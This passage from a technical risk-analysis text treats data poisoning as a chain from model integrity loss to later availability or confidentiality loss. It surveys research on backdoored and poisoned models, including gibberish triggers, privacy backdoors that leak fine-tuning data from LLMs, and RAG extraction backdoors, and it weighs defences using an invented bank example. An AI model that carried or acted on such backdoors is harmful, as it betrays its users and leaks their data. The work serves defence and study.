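The 250-document attack is hard to classify as an integrity or availability loss because the attacker changes the model but the user loses a service. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm uses a poisoned chatbot to summarise letters. When a letter contains the trigger, the bookkeeper gets random characters instead of a summary, even though the letter is unharmed and the chatbot is still running.

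The available definitions differ on whether the gibberish backdoor is an integrity or an availability attack. In the sponge-poisoning paper, Cinà and colleagues class backdoors as integrity attacks and general losses of accuracy as availability attacks, which would make this an integrity attack. In the survey by Cinà and colleagues, an integrity violation leaves normal operation intact, while an availability violation denies service to legitimate users. The gibberish backdoor leaves normal operation intact until the trigger appears, then denies service. The rule that Nelson and colleagues use for spam filters doesn't apply, because gibberish is neither junk let through nor wanted mail rejected. Souly and colleagues call the backdoor a denial-of-service attack.

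TLCTC's definitions don't settle the matter either. No data is gone and the bookkeeper can still reach the chatbot, so this isn't a loss of availability. Loss of accessibility is closer, but Kreinz intended it for cases such as encrypted files.

It is better to treat the model and the service as separate assets. Even if nobody uses the trigger, the model loses integrity during training, when its parameters change in a way the developer never authorised. The service loses availability later, one request at a time. The two losses also need different remedies. Restarting the chatbot or adding servers won't repair the model, but the firm can get its summary at once by sending the letter to another model.

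The loss of service depends on how often the trigger appears. If a chatbot receives a million requests a day and 100 of them contain the trigger, 99.99% still get a normal answer, and many companies wouldn't call that an outage. The loss would be far greater if the trigger were on a web page that the chatbot looks up for a common question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers might put the trigger on their pages to stop chatbots from using their articles.

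Classifying the harm by whether the user can see that something is wrong works for gibberish and misinformation but fails elsewhere. Anyone can tell that random characters are useless, but someone may act on a false statement about anaesthesia. The recipient may never notice, however, that the rival's bid was lost to the junk folder. Gibberish can also go unnoticed if a program copies the chatbot's summaries into client files without anyone reading them, and the files then lose their integrity as well.

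### Recording both losses on a bow-tie

In the chained bow-ties described earlier, the second bow-tie's central event is training on the poisoned data. The first box to its right can be the model's loss of integrity. A line then leads from that box to the loss of service, conditional on the trigger. Showing the two losses separately leaves room for a barrier between them.

If the developer downloaded the poisoned dataset and someone typed in the trigger three months later, an analyst could apply Kreinz's rules and write:

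`#10 + [DRE: I] →[Δt=90d] #1 + [DRE: A]`

The #10 step is when the developer accepts the dataset, and the #1 step is when the trigger is sent through an ordinary input box. Writing A for the second loss stretches Kreinz's definition of availability to include a service that runs but gives no usable answer, so the analyst should add a note.

The path works less well if an innocent user pastes in a letter that happens to contain the trigger, because no second attack step then leads to the loss. Surridge and colleagues would call the loss a secondary effect, and the bow-tie can show it as an ordinary consequence of the altered model.

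The other attacks fit the same layout. Each starts with a loss of integrity in the model, and they differ in what follows.

| Attack | What leads to the later loss | Later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack on a spam filter | Ordinary mail | Availability: wanted letters end up in the junk folder |
| Sponge poisoning | Any input | Availability: slow answers and drained batteries |
| Medical misinformation | A question on the topic | Integrity: false advice |
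| Gibberish backdoor | The trigger | Availability: no usable answer |
| Backdoor in an agent | The trigger | Any kind, depending on the attacker's script |

The agent needs a further bow-tie, because running the attacker's script is a new loss of control (#7) on the user's own computer.

Recording a model's loss of integrity separately from denial of service is most useful before a backdoor has affected any users. A developer who finds a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish can record the loss of integrity and start repairing the model before anyone uses the trigger. If the developer recorded only denial of service, the backdoor would not appear in the records until a user received gibberish.

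## Confidentiality losses from poisoned training data

Poisoned training data can also make a model reveal what other people contributed to the same training set. A spammer with a few accounts at the bookkeeper's mail provider can't read other customers' emails, but can add examples to the spam filter's training data and later see how the filter sorts chosen messages. All the training data shapes the same set of parameters, so the effect of one customer's email on the filter depends on the other examples. The spammer can add examples that make this effect easier to detect.

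### Three kinds of privacy attack

In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be sensitive even if the attacker already has a copy of the record. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with one disease, a person's presence in the data reveals their diagnosis. In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows most of a record and uses the model to work out a missing part, such as whether the person is married. In *data extraction*, the attacker recovers the content itself, such as a card number in an email.

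All three can work on a clean model, because a model tends to have a lower loss on examples it was trained on. Researchers usually measure membership inference by its true-positive rate, the share of real members that the attacker identifies, and its false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members. An attacker who labels every example a member finds all the members but learns nothing, so the true-positive rate matters most when the false-positive rate is very low.

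### Truth Serum

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of poisoning as a way to strengthen these attacks. The attacker in this study adds data once, before training, and can then only query the finished model. The first two rows of the table give true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Data | Poison per target | Clean data | Poisoned data |
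|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | CIFAR-10, 50,000 small images in ten classes | 8 images (0.03% of the training set) | 7% | 59% |
| Attribute inference (gender) | Adult, demographic records of 48,842 people | 16 records (0.07%) | 1% | 30% |
| Extraction of a six-digit secret | WikiText-2, about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia | 64 passages (0.3%) | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

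The abstract's claim that poisoning less than 0.1% of the data is enough therefore holds for the first two attacks but not for the third. The extraction result also assumes that the attacker can choose the text just before the secret, and an attacker who only knew that text gained less.

The small percentages are also per target. To save time, the researchers attacked 250 images at once, so eight copies of each together made up 8% of the training set. With up to 4,000 poisoned images, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, which a developer might notice. They got similar results with only 50 targets, so the attacks don't seem to depend on one another.

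The membership attack adds copies of the target image with a wrong label, so that the original's presence in the training data makes as large a difference to the model as possible. Correctly labelled copies would be useless, because the model would then recognise the image whether or not the original was in the data.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that this can work perfectly against a very simple classifier that sorts each item by a majority vote of the most similar training examples. Suppose a filter uses the three most similar letters, and the target is a wanted letter from a clinic. The attacker adds one exact copy marked as wanted, one exact copy marked as junk, and a slightly altered copy marked as junk. If the real letter is in the training data, it and the two exact copies decide the vote, and "wanted" wins by two to one. If it isn't, the altered copy takes its place and "junk" wins.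 The attacker can therefore learn from the filter's answer whether the customer's letter was in the training data.

The effect on neural networks is similar but less clear-cut. For one picture of a ship, models trained without poison were between 99.98% and 100% confident of the right label, whether or not they had trained on the picture. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, confidence in the right label was at most 2.4% if the real picture was absent and between 0.4% and 28.5% if it was present. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on the real picture. The mislabelled copies had made the picture an outlier, a record that contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, and a model has to change noticeably to fit an outlier.

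Poisoning mainly harms people whose data would otherwise be the least exposed. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, the true-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 43% when four poisoned copies of each were added. Poisoning made little difference to the 5% that were easiest to identify, which were mostly outliers already. A privacy test on typical records in clean data would therefore underestimate what a poisoner could learn.

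A targeted attacker has to know roughly which record to look for. Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attacker with no particular target who supplies half of the training data, as one of two hospitals might when they train a model together. When the attacker gave all of its data the same label, the true-positive rate for everyone else's records rose from 9% to 16%. Cryptography that lets hospitals train a joint model without seeing each other's records does not prevent this attack, because the dishonest hospital follows the protocol but falsifies its data.

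### Privacy backdoors in pretrained models

Two papers from April 2024, both titled *Privacy Backdoors*, describe an attack that starts earlier, in the pretrained model. Many developers download such a model and fine-tune it on their own data. If the publisher has poisoned the model by tampering with its parameters, the fine-tuning data can leak even though every record in it is genuine.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered a small language model so that it would reveal which of a set of chosen records a victim had fine-tuned it on. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the true-positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4% for a collection of personal details and from 2.4% to 93.3% for medical records. The fine-tuned model's loss on other text was no worse, so nothing looked wrong. However, the attacker needed the candidate records in advance, and the fine-tuning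 data contained each of the personal details ten times, which makes them easier to detect.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) designed parameters that act as traps. During fine-tuning, each trap stores one training example and then stops updating, so later training doesn't overwrite it. By inspecting the fine-tuned models, they recovered dozens of examples, including recognisable images and nearly complete sentences. With small models, they could recover examples through queries alone. The tampering lowered the accuracy of the larger models, and they tested it only on classifiers whose owners fine-tuned every parameter.

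### Leaks from fine-tuned language models

A language model can reproduce its training data, so an attacker may not need a list of candidates. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, planted a backdoor in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. After a developer fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 private examples, the model's original publisher could recover up to 76.3% of the questions word for word, or 94.9% if it knew how they began. The attack relies on fine-tuning the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. Training on the answers alone should therefore weaken the attack.

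In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data to make language models reveal secrets that the attacker had never seen. They put 100 invented secrets, such as social security numbers, into the training data of nine models. The attacker knew the wording around each secret but not the secret itself, and added 100 poisoned examples per secret. Afterwards, the models gave the right answer with a probability above 10% for 92% to 100% of the secrets, compared with 0% to 15% for models trained without the poison. At a probability of 10%, the chance of getting the secret at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. Adding 500 or 1,000 examples per secret was less effective than adding 100. However, the models went through their training data 20 times, which encourages memorisation.

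*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes the most ordinary attacker, a user whose contributions a provider collects for fine-tuning. With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,040 genuine ones, the model reproduced 8.84% of other users' questions nearly word for word, up from 2.38%. The best filter tested still missed most of the poisoned examples. The questions were about mathematics, so the loss would matter more to a company that had paid to collect them than to the people who wrote them. The attacker would also have to pick the real questions out of about 40,000 generated ones, many of which the model presumably invented.

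Poisoning can also expose documents that were never in the training data. Many companies connect a language model to a store of private files, and the system retrieves the relevant ones for each question. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, poisoned 5% of a small model's fine-tuning data. A trigger then made the model repeat the retrieved documents word for word in 94.1% of attempts. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGLeak*, reached success rates of 58% to 100% with a less conspicuous leak, but they poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning data.

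### From integrity to confidentiality on the bow-tie

Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, list data poisoning both among the causes of lost integrity or availability and among the causes of lost confidentiality. The list is right, but it doesn't show that the confidentiality loss comes through the integrity loss. A TLCTC path does. If the spammer adds false marks and queries the new filter two months later, an analyst could write:

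`#1 + [DRE: I] →[Δt=60d] #1 + [DRE: C]`

With a tampered pretrained model, the first step would be #10. In both cases the developer loses integrity first, and other people lose confidentiality later. Retraining can't undo a disclosure, so the developer's best chance to act is between the two losses.

The length of that interval depends on who runs the model. A provider that hosts its own filter can withdraw it at any time before the spammer's queries. A developer who publishes a model for download loses this option on release, because attackers can query their own copies unmonitored. It therefore makes sense to treat the release as the last opportunity to apply a barrier.

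The bow-tie also needs a line that reaches the confidentiality loss without passing through poisoning. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an attacker identified 7% of members from a clean model, so a barrier that kept out every poisoned image would reduce the rate from 59% to 7%. A diagram with only the poisoning line would overstate the protection that barrier gives.

### Whether differential privacy breaks the link

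Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of a computation. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training method *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ.

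A small ε, called the privacy budget, means that training gives almost the same range of models with or without the record. A small δ allows for a rare failure of this guarantee. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the parameters in a training step and then adds random noise.

The definition covers any dataset, including a poisoned one. The attacker can still surround a letter with misleading copies, but the letter's own influence stays within the limit. A lemma in *DIME* (2026) turns this into a cap on membership inference: the true-positive rate can't exceed e<sup>ε</sup> times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and with δ too small to matter, the caps are:

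| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No limit from this formula |

The 59% in *Truth Serum* would be impossible with a privacy budget (ε) below about 6.4. Developers have often accepted larger budgets because they assumed that real attacks leak much less than the budget allows. Feng and Tramèr undermined this assumption by building a backdoor whose leakage came close to the theoretical maximum. A budget above 8 is therefore unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the source of the pretrained model.

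Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler defence related to differential privacy, which caps each example's loss, but not differential privacy itself. A moderate cap weakened the targeted poisoning attack but left the ordinary attack, which uses no poisoning, effective. A much stricter cap reduced the ordinary attack's success almost to chance, but poisoning could still triple that success, and the cap raised the model's error rate from 9% to 13%.

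Al Mamun and colleagues show that adding very little noise doesn't protect secrets, but their results don't support their claim of an attack "bypassing even differential privacy defenses". The attack ranks possible secrets by how sharply the model's loss rises when someone changes a digit. It ranked the true secret first only when the noise was so slight that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the true secret scored below the average wrong candidate. Developers are tempted to add very little noise because more of it makes the model worse. The loss on ordinary text was 0.71 with the least noise and 4.81 at ε = 10, a rise in perplexity from about 2 to about 120.

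Larger models trained with far more data do better. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy at ε = 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests on about a million training samples detected no memorisation. The model scored 11% on a trivia benchmark and 52% on easy science questions, compared with 40% and 71% for a similar-sized Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Part of the gap may come from other differences in how Google trained the two models. The developers judged VaultGemma about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

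Differential privacy also makes models less accurate about facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on new Wikipedia articles and checked the claims it then wrote about AI topics. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With it, 33.8% were correct at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before fine-tuning. This loss is hard to avoid because a method that hides a customer's secret also hides a true fact that appears in only one document.

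Even a strict privacy budget can fail to protect repeated text. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, but its training data could include the same document up to seven times. Seven copies raise the effective ε from 2 to 14, which is too high to give a useful limit on leakage. A customer whose address appears in a hundred letters is similarly exposed unless the provider counts all of that customer's letters as one record.

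Differential privacy also does not prevent the integrity loss, since an attacker who adds many records can still change the model. This matters most for the retrieval systems that Peng and colleagues attacked. These systems give the model private documents with each question rather than during training, so differentially private training does not limit how much of those documents a backdoored model can repeat.

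## Controls on each side of a data-poisoning bow-tie

In a data-poisoning bow-tie, differential privacy protects only the path that ends in a loss of confidentiality. A developer also needs controls on the causes and on the losses of integrity and availability, and has to decide which controls are worth paying for. A bank's fraud detector is a useful example because criminals have an obvious reason to poison it.

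### A bow-tie for a fraud detector

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide which payments to hold as possible fraud. Every week, the bank retrains the model from scratch on past payments, using customers' reports to label each one as fraudulent or genuine. The central event is a training run on poisoned data.

The bow-tie has two causes. Criminals may open accounts, send each other suspicious-looking payments and confirm to the bank that the payments were genuine (#1 in TLCTC). Or a thief may log in with a fraud analyst's stolen password and change the marks on older payments (`#4 → #1`).

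The right side of the bow-tie shows three losses. The detector loses integrity if it learns to approve any payment that carries a certain reference, including stolen ones. The bank loses availability if the detector holds so many genuine payments that customers can't pay their bills. Customers lose confidentiality if someone can send test payments and work out from the detector's decisions who has reported a fraud.

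All the figures in the next three tables are invented. The first table shows the frequency of the central event, calculated with the barrier formula.

| Cause | Attempts a year | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Poisoned runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 9 | Low weight for new accounts 0.2, outlier filter 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stolen password | 4 | Second login step 0.1, signature check before training 0.25 | 0.1 |
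| Total | | | 1.0 |

| Loss | Share of poisoned runs | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Cost of one loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 60% | Staff review of approved payments 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Availability | 30% | Test on held-out data 0.1, return to an older model 0.2 | $5,000,000 | $30,000 |
| Confidentiality | 10% | Limit on test payments 0.5 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
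| Total | | | | $650,000 |

To find out what a barrier is worth, the bank can remove it from the calculation and see how much the expected loss rises.

| Barrier removed | Rise in expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| Low weight for new accounts | $2,340,000 |
| Staff review of approved payments | $600,000 |
| Outlier filter | $585,000 |
| Second login step | $585,000 |
| Test on held-out data | $270,000 |
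| Signature check | $195,000 |
| Return to an older model | $120,000 |
| Limit on test payments | $20,000 |

Giving new accounts little weight reduces the expected loss more than any other barrier does. Without it, false reports would poison 4.5 training runs a year instead of 0.9. However, improving it would save only about as much as improving the staff review. Halving its failure rate would save $292,500 a year, compared with $300,000 for halving the staff review's.

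The ranking also depends on how patient the criminals are. If they keep their accounts open for a year and imitate ordinary customers, the rule about new accounts always fails and the outlier filter might fail nine times in ten. The bank would then have 8.2 poisoned runs a year, and the staff review would be worth $4.9 million, more than any other barrier. The review keeps its value because staff check how the detector behaves, regardless of how the poison got in.

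### Provenance, hashes and access limits

A provenance record shows where an item of data came from and who has changed it since. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies, including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, issued guidance on AI data security. It lists provenance records first among its ten practices. The agencies recommend keeping them in a signed database where people can add entries but not change existing ones.

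The signatures rely on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash. A digital signature on the hash shows who vouched for the file. If the bank signs each week's reports as they arrive and checks the signatures before training, it will detect any changes the thief has made to old marks. If it finds any, the guidance says to abort the training run and audit the whole database.

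A hash only detects changes made after someone first signs the data, so the criminals' false reports pass every check because they were already false when they arrived. A thief who has the analyst's signing key as well as the password can also sign the altered marks. Provenance records still help with false reports afterwards, because once the bank recognises one criminal account, it can find everything that account contributed.

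Hashes are less useful for data from the web. They can expose a swapped image in a list such as LAION-400M, provided the publisher attached a hash of each original. But a hash of Wikipedia's regular copy would still match if an attacker had made false edits just before the copy was taken. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

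Freshly crawled pages have no trusted original to compare with, and honest owners often change their pages. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only when the same pair appears on many sites. They advise organisations not to use crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. This is sensible advice for a bank, but it is of little help to a company training a large language model.

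Access limits work against the thief. The bank can require a second login step and let only a few analysts change marks. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its AI Exchange, also recommends a separate, restricted environment for training. The filter should run inside that environment, because if the bank filters the data in an ordinary database, someone with access to that database can add poison afterwards. Access limits don't stop a customer from poisoning the data through the ordinary report form, and they do little to stop an analyst who takes a bribe.

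### Filtering out poisoned records

An outlier filter removes records that differ from the rest. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for deleting a record and a lower one for sending it to a person for review. One common method, activation clustering, groups records by the neurons they activate in a trained model, on the theory that poisoned records should form their own group.

How well poison detection works depends heavily on the attack. In *RPP* (2026), a study of poison detectors, an older method called activation clustering found 97.8% of the images poisoned with BadNets, which adds a simple visible patch, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean images. Against Narcissus, a subtler attack that leaves the labels correct, it found 9.3% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 26.7% of the clean ones, so deleting images at random would have worked better.

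Newer filters do much better in tests. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start with a small set of trusted images, 30 for each class. They train a model on the suspect data and take its internal representation *h* of each image. They then rebuild *h* as closely as possible from the representations *h*<sub>j</sub> of trusted images in the same class and keep the remainder,

*r* = *h* − Σ α<sub>j</sub>*h*<sub>j</sub>,

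where the weights α<sub>j</sub> are at least zero and add up to one. A large remainder alone proves little, because an honest image may simply be unusual. If many remainders in one class point in the same direction, however, a shared trigger is a likely explanation.

Across twelve attacks and three image datasets, SCR found on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each dataset and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average. If 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, a filter at these limits would miss two or three and flag 990 clean ones, so two-thirds of the images it removed would be clean. Losing clean images barely reduced the image classifiers' accuracy. It could harm a fraud detector more, since OWASP warns that filters tend to remove rare but valid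 records, and a new type of fraud is rare at first.

The image tests are also easier than the bank's problem. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) argues that the share of poison within the target class matters, rather than its share of the whole dataset. If the class makes up a fraction *q* of the data and the attacker relabels a further fraction *p* into it, the poisoned share of the class is *p*/(*q* + *p*). With ten equal classes and 1% poison, that is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. In the bank's data, perhaps 98% of payments are genuine. If criminals get another 1% relabelled as genuine, the poisoned share of that class is only 0.01/0.99, or about 1%, so the filter has a much fainter pattern to find.

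There is less research on data like the bank's. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a filter for models that classify network traffic and malware. Like a fraud detector, these models work from tables of features. The filter groups records by selected features and isolates the suspicious groups step by step. It mitigated two attacks that leave labels unchanged. For models that predict a number, such as the expected loss on a payment, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that current defences protect poorly against attacks designed to be inconspicuous.

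Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe a poisoning attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison entered the dataset can't filter it out, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well. The 0.5 in the bank's bow-tie may therefore be far too optimistic for a careful attack, although it is far too pessimistic for a crude one.

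### Robust training

Robust training aims to make the model learn less from any poisoned data that remains. It acts at the centre of the diagram when the central event is a training run, because the run still uses poisoned data.

The government guidance and OWASP suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. This may help against general damage, but the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues make it look like poor protection against backdoors.

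Both sources also recommend an ensemble, in which several models learn from different parts of the data and vote. Suppose the data contains 250 poisoned records, just enough to teach one model a backdoor. If the bank splits the data at random among five models, each gets about 50 of those records, too few to learn the backdoor. The criminals can respond by submitting five times as many false reports, but this takes more effort and makes them easier to notice. OWASP adds that an ensemble becomes less effective as the amount of poisoned data grows.

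A type of model that resists one poisoning attack can be highly vulnerable to another. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits or of clothes. When they gave 20% of the digits wrong labels, logistic regression lost seven percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one. But when they planted a backdoor, the random forest gave images containing the trigger the attacker's chosen label at least 99% of the time. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the same training set, so nearly all of them learn from poisoned images.

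### Testing the trained model

Developers normally test the finished model on data set aside from training, which detects broad damage. In Khan and Abusaqer's study, logistic regression classified 90.05% of the digits correctly after clean training and 83.00% after training with 20% of the labels wrong.

The same test can miss a backdoor completely. The researchers added a small white square to the corner of some training images and labelled them all as class 0. With 20% of the data poisoned, logistic regression still classified 89.80% of ordinary digits correctly, but it misclassified 98.8% of those with the square. The test set had 2,000 images, so chance alone would make the accuracy vary by more than the quarter-point difference. Across all 18 backdoored models, the trigger worked between 96.7% and 100% of the time.

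If the bank takes its test data from customers' reports, the criminals may have poisoned that data too. A detector that has learned to treat payments with a certain reference as genuine will then score well, because fraudulent test payments with that reference are also labelled genuine. The bank needs a test set that its own investigators have labelled.

Testers can also search for triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined six adapters, small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour, by trying many opening phrases and looking for any that produced the attacker's behaviour unusually often. The highest rate for any phrase was 2% for a clean adapter and for one with five poisoned training examples, too few to create a backdoor. It was 28% for the adapter with 15 poisoned examples, 53% for the one with 20, and 100% for those with 25 and 50.

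However, the list of phrases included the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't know. With 15 or 20 poisoned examples, only the real trigger stood out, so a tester without it would probably have found nothing. With 25 or more, several other phrases also worked, so the test might have succeeded without the real trigger.

After release, the bank can monitor the detector's decisions. As a rule of thumb in the government guidance, slow changes in performance suggest that real-world data has drifted from the training data, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. For a fraud detector, the speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause, because real fraud can change overnight and criminals who know about the weekly retraining can add false reports a few at a time.

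### Rollback and retraining

Once the bank finds poisoned data, the fastest remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model. If the false reports began six weeks ago, last week's model has the same fault, so the bank must go back about seven weeks, to a detector that was not trained on the latest frauds. It can do this only if it has kept old models and knows when the poisoning started. Rollback is best used to gain time while the bank removes the false reports and retrains the model, though neither rollback nor retraining recovers the stolen payments.

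Retraining works if the bank has found nearly all of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, removed the part they assumed a developer had identified, and retrained the model. Removing 80% of the manipulated data wasn't enough, even though that left only about 0.2% of the dataset manipulated. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the same trigger from the remaining poison.

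Some methods can instead work from a partial list of the poisoned data. Selective synaptic dampening weakens the parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the other data. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, it removed a simple patch backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned images. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

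### Machine unlearning

Selective synaptic dampening is a form of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each one the exact list of poisoned records and 10% of the computing used for the original training. One model was an image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The other was GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. The poison made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the data.

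No method removed every kind of poison. For attacks meant to lower general accuracy, the image classifier scored as follows.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which trains a student model from a teacher | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
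| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Reversing the training on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

The paper's title is a little too strong for this kind of damage. With 1,250 poisoned images, further training on clean data recovered 17 of the nearly 20 points of accuracy that the attack had removed. Several other methods did more harm than the poison, and an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes.

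Further training usually failed, however, against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even when general accuracy recovered. A bank that judged the repair by accuracy would wrongly think it had worked. Reversing the training helped against these attacks in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

To measure what remained, the researchers used a harmless kind of poison. They added a known pattern of random noise ξ, with standard deviation ε, to some training images. Afterwards they calculated

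*I* = *g* · ξ / (ε‖*g*‖),

where *g* shows how the model's loss changes as each pixel of the original image changes. If the model has forgotten the noise, *I* averages zero over many images. If the average is above zero, some influence remains. This test revealed traces in models that had passed an ordinary membership-inference test, so passing the ordinary test is not good evidence that a model has forgotten its poison.

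Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned records move the parameters further than ordinary records, so a small computing budget isn't enough to move the parameters back. Poisoned records also move the parameters in directions that clean data barely affects. The second explanation fits backdoors well, since clean data seldom contains the trigger.

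*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success against poison varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. OWASP is more hopeful about "selective amnesia". This method trains the model on clean data with random labels, so that it loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task. On handwritten digits, this was about 30 times faster than training from scratch and needed clean data equal to only 0.1% of the training set. Digits are an easy test, and a developer should check the retrained model with the actual trigger if it is known.

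The bank has little reason to risk unlearning, because it already retrains its detector every week and would save at most one ordinary training run. The operator of a large language model that took months to train has more reason to try it.

### Where the guidance and FRAME place causes and losses

The government guidance sorts risks into the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. A poisoned dataset from a supplier belongs in the first two groups, because the supply chain is a route by which poison arrives and modified data is what arrives. Unlike a bow-tie, the guidance doesn't separate causes from losses, and it includes harms such as inaccurate results and poor decisions in the description of each risk. It also covers accidents, including drift, duplicate records and missing labels on data, which a firm using TLCTC has to add for itself. It gives no failure rates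 for its controls and calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

OWASP sorts causes by point of entry. It describes the loss as one of integrity in the model's behaviour, which may lead to failed fraud detection, safety problems or legal liability. Its entry on data poisoning also distinguishes sabotage, which affects regular inputs, from backdoors. The entry doesn't link poisoning to a loss of confidentiality, so a bank that built its bow-tie from that entry alone would leave out that loss.

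Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, come closest to a bow-tie. FRAME is a risk assessment method for attacks on machine-learning systems. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one chosen attacker. Some answers describe what makes an attack feasible, such as how easily the attacker can alter training data or labels. Others rate the severity of impacts on integrity, availability and privacy. FRAME multiplies the feasibility scores, rescales the product and multiplies it by the success rate of similar attacks in published research. This gives a likelihood *L* for attacks through digital inputs and another for physical ones, which it combines as an OR gate would. The risk score is

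*S* = 10 × *L* × *I*, with *I* = 1 − Π(1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>),

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the severity of each impact from 0 to 1. The paper prints the formula for *I* without the initial "1 −", which would make the risk fall as the damage grew. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so this is presumably a misprint. With a likelihood of 0.5 and impacts of 0.6 and 0.5, *I* is 0.8 and the score is 4 out of 10.

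FRAME can also represent a barrier. In one example, the most serious attack on an online shop's model for ranking product reviews scored 5.984. Training the model on examples of such attacks cut their success rate to 30%, so the score fell to 1.795. The 30% is the barrier's probability of failure, and it multiplies the score just as a failure probability does on a line of the bank's bow-tie.

The researchers tried FRAME on six working systems, including an email malware classifier and the review-ranking model. The systems' owners agreed with its rankings. Three experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, the accuracy of individual attack scores at 9.2 and their relevance at 8.9. The experts saw FRAME's output first and agreed on their ratings as a group, so their ratings reflect only how reasonable the rankings seemed to them. Asking them to rank the attacks before seeing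 the output would have been a harder test. The success rates are also uncertain. A language model extracted them from research papers, with an average accuracy score of 0.8 on the 50 records the researchers checked, and 56% of the papers were about computer vision.

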